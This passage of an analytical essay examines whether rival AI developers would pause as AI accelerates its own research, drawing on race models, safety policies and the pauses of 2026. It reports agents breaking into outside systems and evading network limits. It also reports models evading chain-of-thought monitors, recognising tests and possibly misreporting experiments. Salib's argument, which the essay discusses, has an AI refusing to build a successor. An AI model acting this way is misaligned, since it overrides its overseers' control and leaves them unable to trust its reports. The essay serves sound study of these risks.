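The result also depends heavily on whether A thinks it is safer than B. In the table below, B's risk stays at 10% and the payoffs are unchanged, so being overtaken is always worth −8.2.

| Risk if A leads | Value to A of continuing | Chance of B following that would justify stopping |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5 | 96% |
| 10% | −1 | 55% |
| 15% | −6.5 | 13% |
| 20% | −12 | None needed: A should stop even if B won't |

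But once A's risk passes about 16.5%, A does better to let B win. A higher *L* makes the difference in safety more important, so with *L* at 1,000 the threshold falls to 10.7%. A developer that cared enormously about catastrophe would therefore hand over the lead to a rival that was even slightly safer.

A developer would also try harder to keep the lead from a rival that was slightly less safe. Tan calls this extra motive the "saviour premium". It equals the harm from the catastrophe multiplied by the difference in safety, so the people most afraid of AI can have the strongest reason to build it first. His examples are Amodei's case for staying at the frontier to influence industry standards, Musk's launch of xAI as a corrective to OpenAI and Google, and Altman's preference for a democratic AGI over an authoritarian one.

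Two rivals can each believe they are the safer one, though at most one of them can be right. If A and B each put their own risk at 5% and the other's at 10%, each will demand near certainty before it stops. The reversal in the bottom row occurs only if an organisation concludes that it is the more dangerous of the two, and its own staff are poorly placed to judge that impartially.

The example also treats the risks as fixed, but racing probably raises them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that faster development leaves less time for safety research on systems at each level of capability. Much of that research evaluates risks, and learning that a system is unsafe is of little use if the race keeps the developer from stopping. A developer that plans to win the race and make AI safe along the way should therefore expect to do worse at safety than one with no rival. The same is true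 of its rival. If both risks rise from 10% to 20%, A still prefers continuing to being overtaken, although it would now join a halt if B had a 27% chance of following.

### What self-accelerating research adds

A developer whose model speeds up its own research has more to lose by coming second. Suppose developer A is three months ahead of developer B on the same path. A's lead stays at three months however fast they go, but each month contains more progress as the pace rises. The table gives that progress in months at the old pace.

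| Pace | Progress between A and B | Progress A forgoes by pausing for two months |
|---|---|---|
| Old pace | 3 months | 2 months |
| Twice as fast | 6 months | 4 months |
| Ten times as fast | 30 months | 20 months |

A three-month lag in B's model, which customers might hardly notice at the old pace, would be equivalent to two and a half years at ten times that pace. In the payoff example, the larger gap raises *W* and lowers *S*. If *W* doubled to 20, continuing would be worth 8 to A, and A would refuse a joint halt worth 5 even if B were certain to keep to it. Acceleration can therefore turn a coordination problem back into a prisoner's dilemma.

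For the same reason, a developer loses more by delaying, which makes it less willing to stop just when its models are changing fastest. It can still pause for up to three months without losing first place, but it would have to use those months to examine a system much less like anything it had studied before.

A developer has reason to keep going if it thinks a lead *might* compound, even if it doesn't expect an endless intelligence explosion. METR's estimate for Anthropic gives rivals some reason to think one might. If acceleration fades after a few doublings, or if developers learn quickly from one another, the lead will be worth less than they feared, but they may find this out only after racing for it.

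Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025) explains that hardware has slowed the race between developers, who have had to wait for new generations of chips and for the money to buy them. Developers can also see roughly how many chips a rival has, which lets them rule out the possibility that it is secretly racing ahead. Rapid gains from software alone would remove both the delay and this reassurance. Forethought worries that developers would then believe they must "rush or fall behind".

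The same research note proposes that a developer pause if AI has plausibly doubled the pace of software progress, for example by achieving three years of progress in 18 months, unless the developer has strong protective measures in place. METR's estimate puts Anthropic somewhere near that threshold, though it covers overall capabilities, not just software. One proposed measure is a limit on how fast a developer advances, but the developer could exceed the limit to avoid falling behind a "demonstrably less cautious" competitor. This exception is reasonable in theory, but a developer that already thinks of itself as the careful one will find it easy to invoke.

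Automation also makes the research harder to supervise. Lermen calculates that 10,000 AI researchers would produce about a trillion tokens a day, roughly 10,000 times as much text as 1,000 full-time employees could read. He also expects automation to speed up capability research more than alignment research, because computers can score a coding test but not a model's honesty. If he is right, the risk rises as the research accelerates, which is a reason to stop. But that reason applies equally to every developer that has automated its research, so it has the same limited effect as a rise in both *p* and *p*′.

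### Secrecy and money

A developer can profit from a model that does AI research even if it doesn't release the model. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Eleven worked or had worked at frontier developers, nine were academics, and five came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits.

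Twenty of the 25 researchers interviewed named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. In 18 interviews, researchers said it would amplify all the other risks, and in 17 they worried that AI would outpace people's ability to understand or control it. Six said that whoever automated research first might gain lasting power over everyone else. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. Academics were generally more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the companies, who said they discussed it regularly at work with their leaders' encouragement.

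Seventeen researchers expected companies or governments to keep more of the most capable coding and research models to themselves. Twenty researchers gave a clear answer on whether companies would release models that can do AI research. Half expected the models to stay internal, a fifth expected a public release, and the rest thought it would depend on the company or on governments.

| Reason to keep the model internal | Interviews | Reason to release it | Interviews |
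|---|---|---|---|
| It would help competitors | 12 | Investors and the need for revenue | 10 |
| Chips are worth more for research | 10 | Government intervention | 7 |
| Others could copy or misuse it | 6 | Business model and culture | 6 |

One researcher guessed that $100,000 of computing could do AI research worth $1 million in salaries. If so, a company that rented those chips to customers would give up a lot of valuable research. Keeping the model secret also weakens outside pressure to stop, because regulators and rivals can't react to a model they don't know about.

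The interviews have limits as evidence. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and those who accepted were probably more interested in the subject than most. Seven of the participants were found through papers on topics such as recursive self-improvement. One person devised the categories, and Claude did some of the sorting. Still, the interviews show that many people close to this work consider it very dangerous and that companies are pursuing it anyway, as one would expect from the race models.

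Financial pressure was the most common reason for expecting release. A start-up founder said that many researchers think mainly about superintelligence, while the companies "need to raise another $20 billion every year" and have to show investors growing revenue. Pressure to sell products isn't quite the same as pressure to automate research. A company could in theory satisfy its investors by making today's models cheaper and more reliable. That becomes difficult if investors are paying partly for recursive self-improvement, as Google DeepMind's strategy chief has suggested.

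Long-term commitments to buy computing add to the pressure because they make a slower year a threat to the company's survival. Suppose a developer has agreed to pay $20 billion a year for chips and earns $15 billion a year from its current models. Investors may cover the difference as long as they expect better models. If the developer announces a halt, they may leave, while the bill for the chips stays the same. The developer could use its research chips to serve more customers, but only if there were enough demand, and it would soon start losing customers to a rival's newer model.

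This pressure varies across the industry. Some of the researchers told Field and colleagues that laboratories inside large technology companies may have more freedom to hold models back than companies that depend on selling access to them. Google could probably survive a year without a new model more easily than OpenAI or Anthropic. But a rich parent company can also pay for a longer race, so this freedom doesn't necessarily make a developer more likely to stop.

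### Selfish reasons to stop

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can stop developing their technology and keep earning money from what they already have. Only further development risks disaster. If another month of work would raise a firm's future profits by 3% and carry a 1% chance of ending them for good, the firm should continue. Once the risk exceeds the gain, it should stop, provided that its rival stops too.

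If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the point where these rates are equal, because the firm that stops first knows that its rival will notice and then have every reason to stop too. But if firms are slow to notice, one that stops may fall far behind before its rival responds, and in the worst case neither ever stops.

This result is more hopeful than Tan's, even though it assumes that firms care only about profit. The people who run AI companies have a further reason to be careful, because the worst catastrophes would also kill them and their families. But the model also assumes that firms know the risk. If one executive puts the monthly risk at 1% and another puts it at 0.01%, they will want to stop at very different times, and the less worried one will determine how fast development goes.

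A developer with a large lead can be cautious with less risk of losing the race. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader whose advantage is at least as large as the enmity can take full precautions and still win. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models a race between two countries, similarly finds that the frontrunner may be secure enough to pause, while the country behind is tempted to cut corners.

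Fudenberg and Koh (2026) examine the leader's choice in more detail in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, two firms can each speed up, slow down or pause at any time, while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible only when the more advanced firm passes the level that safety research can handle. The outcome depends on the effective hazard, which measures how dangerous it is to race from that limit. The table uses one of their examples, in which safety research advances at half the firms' top speed.

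| Effective hazard | What the firms do |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Race: they can't sustain a safe pace |
| 0.5 to 1 | Either race or keep to a safe pace, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above 1 | Keep to a safe pace: endless racing is no longer stable |

When the firms keep to a safe pace, the leader may slow down or pause while its rival catches up, and then they advance together no faster than safety research allows. A leader that tries this against a rival that never slows ends up worse off than if it had kept racing, by about 1.5% when the hazard is 0.9 and its advantage is small. That loss is enough to keep a profit-maximising firm in the race, but its small size suggests that a modest outside incentive could sometimes change the decision.

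Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their models. Suppose a firm's progress becomes visible only after six months. If it secretly races at full speed while its rival keeps to the safe pace, which is half as fast, it will be three months ahead before the rival finds out. In the middle range of the table, firms can sustain the safe pace only if this delay is short enough. The analysis also leaves out self-improvement, since it treats each firm's top speed as fixed. If the hidden model were also speeding up the firm's research, the secret lead would be larger and the temptation to race stronger.

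Staff and governments can also make it harder for a developer to continue. Fudenberg and Koh cite a July 2026 statement in which 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to support work on ways to pace AI development. A company can't easily replace its best researchers, so it has a selfish reason to keep them from leaving in protest. But an employee who thinks a rival would be worse may stay for the same reason the company keeps going.

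Government action was the second most common reason that researchers in Field and colleagues' study gave for expecting companies to release their models. One of them thought the FBI would raid a company that kept such a capability to itself. Restraint also has some public support. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* cites a February 2026 Pew survey in which 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. A serious accident might strengthen these reactions, but Tan expects such warnings to fail because the prize for winning stays as large as before. That seems too strong, since an accident can also change what people believe about the risk, and in the payoff example a higher risk makes a developer more willing to join a halt.

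### Would the model build its own successor?

The legal scholar Peter Salib suggests that the reluctance might come from the AI itself. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) argues that a capable AI with its own goals would have the same reasons as people to avoid creating a more powerful AI. When Salib writes that an AI "fears" something, he means only that it would act as if it did.

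Salib's main example is an AI that makes paper clips. To get more steel, it builds a more powerful AI whose goal is to collect steel. The new system starts taking apart the hardware the first one runs on, and resists when the first one tries to switch it off. Giving the successor a copy of the original goal may not help, because if each system gets credit only for the paper clips it makes itself, the first AI has built a stronger competitor for the same resources. Salib thinks most of this difficulty remains even if an AI rewrites its own code.

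Whether an AI would hold back from improving itself depends on the order in which it gains the abilities to improve itself, to recognise the danger of doing so, and to align the improved version with its own goals. Salib expects AI systems to recognise the danger well before they can remove it, since people already recognise it but can't yet remove it. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time at around human level, if AI systems get to decide. He also thinks AI systems could agree among themselves to hold back more easily than competing companies can.

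The argument usefully corrects the assumption that any AI able to improve itself would do so. But it applies to systems that have stable goals of their own and can refuse the work. Developers train their models to do what they are asked, and would treat a refusal to work on the next model as a fault to fix. Claude already does a large share of the work at Anthropic, so any such reluctance hasn't stopped AI from helping to build its successors. A company could also divide the work into tasks so small that none of them amounts to building a successor.

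An AI fully aligned with its developer would have no separate reason to hold back either. It would build the next model if the developer wanted one, so the outcome would depend on the developer's incentives. Salib's argument matters most under strong recursion, when people no longer set the tasks. Even then, the plateau he describes would happen because AI systems had their own goals and enough power to act on them against the company's wishes.

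## What have developers done when they had reason to stop?

Years before any model could speed up its own research, AI companies promised to stop or pause under certain conditions. In 2018 OpenAI promised to stop competing if a careful rival got close to AGI first, and in 2023 Anthropic promised to pause if its models' capabilities outpaced its safety measures. Anthropic withdrew its promise in February 2026. That November it announced that it had met its own threshold for AI-driven acceleration, and it continued developing models. Developers paused parts of their work during 2026, though usually because of a security failure.

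### From promises to plans

The promise in OpenAI's charter is more unusual, because keeping it would mean giving up the race. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. The charter leaves the specifics to case-by-case agreements, but says a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, this amounts to promising very little enmity towards a careful rival.

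OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is careful enough and close enough to AGI. Anyone who accepts forecasts as short as Lifland and colleagues' might think a leading developer already meets the two-year condition. But in September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might one day look back on GPT-6 Astra as the first AGI, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. A company that thinks it is in front would see no rival ahead of it to assist. That same month, *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* (Bensinger, 2026) described OpenAI as scrambling to gain ground on Anthropic among business customers.

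Anthropic's promise to pause applied to its own models, whatever its rivals were doing. It came in the first version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which set stricter precautions for more dangerous models. Before giving up that promise, Anthropic retreated from a smaller commitment in the same policy. In 2023 it had committed to defining the fourth of its safety levels by the time its models reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the third level in May 2025 without fully defining the fourth. Anthropic replied that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked, and that its current policy did contain capability thresholds for the fourth. That policy still lacked the detailed warning-sign tests that the original commitment had included.

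In February 2026, version 3.0 of the policy dropped the commitment to pause. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that promises by one company no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead. This roughly matches what the race models predict for a leader with a rival close behind.

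A pause had also become far more expensive. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical blog post, points out that investors valued Anthropic at around $4 billion when it made the commitment and at $380 billion when it removed it. Its author doesn't claim that the money caused the change, and accepts that Kaplan's logic is sound. But Anthropic removed the commitment after stopping had become expensive, and a promise to stop is only useful if the developer keeps it then.

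Anthropic replaced the commitment with published safety roadmaps, which it can change, and a risk report every three to six months. Major advances in capability also need approval from senior executives, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz thinks these approvals matter more than most of the text, but considers the policy as a whole "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". The trust's veto is also limited because the founders and employees together can overrule it, as he notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, his account of the company's share-offering documents.

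Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, offered a reasonable defence of changing these policies. He compared them to the early version of a product, which a company releases quickly and improves as it finds problems. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024), he argued that rigorous research on AI risk could take decades to mature, so waiting for polished rules might mean having none in time. He expected companies to revise their commitments often and thought critics should check whether the companies were resolving the open questions.

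That works well for details such as which tests to run. It is less convincing for the promise to pause, because Anthropic concluded that it shouldn't have to stop alone, rather than finding a better way to decide when to stop. Mowshowitz says that people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions they couldn't later revise.

### Thresholds for self-improvement

The largest developers have also written thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. The table below describes OpenAI's framework of April 2025, Google DeepMind's of September 2025 and Anthropic's policy of July 2026. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was going to rewrite its safety rules, so OpenAI may have changed its wording since.

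| Threshold | What counts as crossing it | What the developer must then do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model helps each researcher as much as a strong mid-career research engineer would | Have adequate safeguards before release |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman AI research scientist, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Have safeguards during development too, and halt until it has specified them |
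| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | Tighten security and review the safety case before release or large-scale internal use |
| Google DeepMind, automation | The model can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at comparable cost | The same, with stronger security |
| Anthropic, dramatic acceleration | Progress is twice as fast as before AI helped much, plausibly because of AI | Make models harder to steal and monitor its own AI development |

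Only OpenAI's Critical level involves a halt, and it is much harder to reach than Anthropic's threshold. METR estimates that Anthropic's pace has doubled, whereas OpenAI's speed measure requires a pace five times that of 2024. If OpenAI were progressing as fast as Anthropic, it could truthfully report that it was well below the speed at which it had promised to halt.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies the same two levels to cybersecurity, where a model has already reached Critical. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was so capable that it needed extra protection during development as well as at release, according to CNA's *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails*. The model went on sale two days later. OpenAI had strengthened its controls in August, so the announcement came near the end of that work. Still, OpenAI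 responded to its most severe rating by adding safeguards and restricting a version of the product, and it went ahead with the release.

OpenAI also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. That provision, like Anthropic's new condition about its lead, makes one company's caution depend on another's. Google DeepMind hasn't yet had to show what it would do, since its report on Argon found no significant acceleration.

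### Anthropic meets its threshold

Anthropic's threshold has had the clearest test. According to Cotra, Anthropic's July 2026 policy sets two conditions for "dramatically accelerated progress". The first is that Anthropic observes or expects improvement in overall capabilities at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research. The second is that the speed-up plausibly comes from AI automating research, rather than from faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

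The word "expect" makes the threshold an early warning. Suppose a company's models are improving 1.7 times as fast as they used to, and it forecasts that a model due in January will raise this to 2.2 times. The company has met the threshold even though none of its existing models has.

METR had already criticised Anthropic for paying too little attention to this kind of acceleration. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR objected that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it, and asked for evidence that would give earlier warning. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as negative. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but largely because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model, and it would probably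 have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone.

METR (2026) separately reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage the company's work. After each review, METR expected Anthropic to publish a revised version. So outside reviewers can get the company to publicly improve its reasoning, but neither review tested whether they could get it to stop anything.

By August, Anthropic had less evidence for its reassurance. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity blogger's reading of the document, notes that the company kept its rating for automated research at "low" but with less conviction. Models scored so highly on its best tests of research tasks that the tests no longer showed how capable the models were. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude was writing a large majority of the company's merged code.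 Anthropic still judged that it had not reached a doubling.

The company's position then changed within three months. In early November, it warned in an amended share-offering document that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. It added that it hadn't always noticed significant accelerations immediately and might miss one in future, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. This is a serious weakness in any policy that takes effect only when the company notices an acceleration.

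METR published its estimate that week, and the next day Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Her conclusion depends on how one reads the two conditions. If overall progress has to double and AI has to be the main cause, METR's central estimate is just about enough. If AI alone has to double progress, the estimate falls short, because its AI-driven part is only a factor of about 1.7.

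In a second amendment on 10 November, Anthropic said it had determined that it met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article that also credits a bot as an author, quotes this passage. On 9 November, Anthropic had published the system card (the technical and safety document) for its new Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it judged that this model had not met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the system card's judgment concerns a single model and the amendment concerns the company's future research.

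Anthropic deserves some credit for this. It could have waited for a released model to cross the line, or relied on the narrower reading, and outsiders would have struggled to prove it wrong. It also had reasons other than candour, since omitting a known risk from a share-offering document can bring legal trouble, and a company about to sell shares may not mind telling investors that its research is speeding up.

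Meeting the threshold didn't oblige Anthropic to stop. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by this point the company planned to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happened inside its AI development. These measures would help if a model were stolen or misbehaved, but they don't slow the research, so a company could carry them out perfectly while its models improved faster every month.

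Anthropic has gone somewhat beyond those plans. In an essay on 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that the company had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. He also announced a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses each new frontier model for research that would make later models more capable. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes the essay and points out that the delay was not new. Anthropic had already told investors on 26 October that it had recently postponed pretraining "for more than a month", so it decided on the delay before it determined that it had met the threshold, and only the 14-day wait could be a response to that determination.

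In the same offering documents, Anthropic told investors that it didn't currently expect to be able to safely let Claude design its successors without meaningful human oversight, and that it was considering a policy change to preserve human control. That would rule out strong recursion for now but not the weaker kind, and METR found that most of the acceleration comes from AI that assists people.

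### GPT-6.2 Astra and the High rating

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, a week after Anthropic's determination. OpenAI rated it High for self-improvement in the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published the same day. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) confirms the rating and adds that the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol fell below that level. About four months earlier, in its July card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI had rated none of that generation's models High.

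Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes the five tests that OpenAI reported. The model had to:

- find out why real OpenAI experiments had failed, from their code and logs
- write a faster version of a small program for an OpenAI chip
- cut the time needed to train a small language model to a set standard
- improve an already trained model within a fixed budget
- build machine learning models that predict held-out data from past competitions

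Mowshowitz considers the improvement on the third test a huge jump. A computer can check the results of all five tasks, so they measure the engineering side of research much better than the choice of what to study. He thinks the tasks are adequate only if OpenAI combines them with its experience of using the model internally.

The High level requires safeguards before release, which suits danger from customers, but self-improvement mostly creates danger inside the company. OpenAI describes how a model doing research could alter test results or give misleading accounts of experiments. Such contributions might pass for ordinary work and compromise later models. That could happen months before any customer gets access. OpenAI had been using GPT-6.2 internally before the release, and reports that it expanded monitoring for misaligned behaviour and strengthened containment during training.

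Those safeguards depend partly on reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading this monitoring in some tests and showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. Mowshowitz says monitors can still catch attempts at sabotage or escape when they have access to both the reasoning and the actions, but he doubts the safeguards would be enough "if it mattered most". Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had warned at the September launch that "progress in intelligence does not guarantee progress in alignment".

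OpenAI disclosed the rating and its monitoring problems, and its framework doesn't call for a halt at High. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* also announced token prices for the new Astra 20% below GPT-6 Astra's. This was the first time a released OpenAI model had crossed a self-improvement threshold, and it had no visible effect on when the company sold the model.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some work in 2026 after their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests. CNA reports that OpenAI paused much of its model development for two weeks. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes this more narrowly as a pause in reinforcement learning for models OpenAI was preparing to release. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and developers reward it for success. OpenAI explained in *Path to Astra*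 (2026) that it also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic described its measures in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

OpenAI paused training again in September. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) attributes the pause to an agent that got past network restrictions during training, while the Associated Press connected it to earlier incidents involving government websites. Days later, the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg said that month that Meta had delayed launching Muse AI because of safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse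 AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

| Developer | What stopped | How long | Trigger | What resumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Wide release of Mythos | February to June | Safety concerns about the model | Release |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for upcoming releases | Two weeks in August; the largest run waited until 28 August | Agents' attack on another company | Training, then the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September |
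| Anthropic | Outside cyber tests and higher-risk training tasks | Several weeks for the training tasks | Models' breaches of real organisations | The higher-risk training |
| OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | From late September, with no end date set | An agent that evaded network restrictions | At least testing and use, by the release of GPT-6.2 Astra |
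| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved | The model exceeded its authority in tests | A successor, seven weeks later |
| Meta | Release of a Muse model | Unclear | Safety and security concerns | Unclear |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next base model | At least six weeks | Weak protection against theft, and alignment | Due to start in January |
| Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model for capability research | 14 days per model | Concern about AI building its successors | Full use after the wait |

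### Could they afford it?

These pauses show that a frontier developer can stop important work without collapsing. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra within a week of restarting its largest training run. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% the morning its pretraining delay made headlines. Some of that rise probably came from index funds, which had to buy the shares that day, but investors clearly didn't treat the six-week delay as a disaster.

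Anthropic could also pay for a longer pause than any it has tried. Mowshowitz's reading of its finances puts its cash at $131 billion, and its operations brought in more money than they used in the first half of 2026. But it has committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing, about six times that cash. It can easily afford a delay of a few weeks, but a halt of several years would leave it paying for chips it had bought expecting much better models.

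Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos is the best evidence that a developer will accept a competitive loss. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so. He was defending his company, and nobody outside it can measure the lead. But giving up four months of wide release is a substantial sacrifice.

The sacrifice was mostly commercial, however. A company that holds back a release can still let its own staff use the model, and many of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed expected companies to keep their best research models internal anyway. Delaying a release could even speed up research by leaving more chips for the developer's own work. A delay therefore doesn't show that a company would stop using AI to improve AI.

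Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode challenged Anthropic's record more broadly, citing, among other things, Claude's share of AI research tasks, the company's spending on faster research and the end of its commitment to pause. Amodei responded by listing sacrifices the company had made, such as strictly filtering biological questions and refusing to sell to Chinese-owned companies. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agrees that these sacrifices were substantial. However, most of them limited who could use Claude or what they could use it for, and only the Mythos delay held back a more capable model.

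### What the pauses left running

Most of the pauses covered only part of a company's work. OpenAI held back some training in August while it prepared Astra for release. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, according to The Indian Express, so its pause in higher-risk training didn't stop it from completing more capable systems around the same time. Anthropic also released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two further models in November, ten days before its shares began trading.

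The delay to pretraining is harder to judge. At twice its old pace, Anthropic would lose about as much progress in a complete six-week standstill as it used to make in three months. But researchers can keep improving existing models and testing ideas for the next one while they wait, so the loss must be smaller. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or can check when the work restarts, but accepts that the delay was probably real, because a false statement in an offering document carries legal risk.

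Only the 14-day wait directly interrupts the process by which AI speeds up AI research, and a rough calculation suggests the interruption is small. Suppose Anthropic trains a new frontier model every six weeks, roughly as it did between July and October, and each one doubles how much its researchers can get done. If labour and chips are equally important, research goes 41% faster with the new model than with the old one. Using the old model for two of every six weeks would lower the average pace by about 10%. The slowdown would be smaller if each model brought a smaller improvement.

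The wait also exempts safety, security and alignment research. This makes sense because developers already use capable AI to monitor other AI systems and to study alignment. Dean Ball argues that AI safety would be much harder without such help, which is one of his reasons for opposing a ban on using AI to improve AI. But alignment research can also make models more capable, and Anthropic decides which projects are exempt. The company describes the wait as an experiment.

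What triggered the pauses matters more than how long they lasted. When an AI agent breaks into another organisation, there is a victim, the press reports it and regulators may investigate. The developer can also identify what failed, fix it and restart. Accelerating research looks like success from inside the company, and the developer can't end it by fixing a fault. A developer that stopped because its research was going too fast would have to decide what would make it safe to continue, and if that were better alignment research, it might wait for years.

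Companies' responses to security failures are therefore weak evidence of what they would do about acceleration. The business incentives are different too. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's offering documents as saying that the core of its business plan is "closing the loop", its term for AI that builds better AI, and that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to do so. He also understands the company to be saying that it would let outside evaluators in even if other companies didn't, but would slow down only if the whole industry did. OpenAI still aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and none of its pauses changed that date.

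## What would make stopping a rational choice for rivals?

A developer that is willing to stop alongside its rivals needs some assurance that they will stop. In the earlier payoff example, stopping made sense only if the developer thought its rival was more than 55% likely to stop too. Agreements and inspections can raise that likelihood, while laws and threats can make continuing less attractive whatever the rival does.

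The simplest agreement is a conditional commitment, in which each developer promises to go slowly for as long as it can see the others doing so. A developer risks little by making this promise, because it can carry on as before if the others refuse. But the agreement works only if its terms are precise enough for everyone to recognise a breach, and if developers learn of a breach soon enough to respond.

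### From an option to a request

Anthropic asked for something like this on 4 June 2026 in *When AI builds itself*, which said the world should have the option of slowing or briefly pausing frontier development. Nairametrics reports that Anthropic wouldn't go first, because a slowdown by one company would mainly let less cautious ones take the lead. A credible pause would need clear rules about what started and ended it. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Urges Industry Coordination to Allow for a 'Pause' in AI Development* adds that developers would verify that their rivals had slowed.

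Stokel-Walker (2026) writes in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* that the proposal gave few specifics. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told him that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown and that Elon Musk would never agree to one.

In July 2026, the employees' open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asked the American government to help develop tools for pacing AI development. Dario Amodei signed it, according to Semafor's *Trump eyes more AI restrictions following OpenAI's model going rogue*, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, stresses that the letter didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, which helped people with different views of the danger to sign it.

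By September Amodei wanted the slowdown itself. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first of the three steps, admitting evaluators, which doesn't slow development. Amodei argued that a pause would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to show how dangerous ones might behave. He thinks researchers could now learn a great deal from an extra year or two. According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Sam Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis all expressed support, and Altman promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators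 too. His promise is a small example of one company's commitment prompting another's, though on the least demanding of the three steps.

### Evaluators at the next desk

Embedded evaluators could tell competing companies what their rivals are doing without revealing the rivals' secrets. Under Amodei's plan, they would have desks, badges and company computers, and could speak directly to staff. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) explains that they could publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control. The company could remove sensitive information but couldn't remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks.

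METR's November report shows that verification is promising but difficult, because Anthropic's redactions kept outsiders from checking the estimate. A rival deciding whether to slow down might need much less detail. If two companies agreed to use at most a tenth of their chips for capability research, each would only need to know, from a source it trusted, whether the other had kept to the limit.

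The answer would also have to come quickly. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. In that time, a company progressing twice as fast as before would make as much progress as it used to make in about five months.

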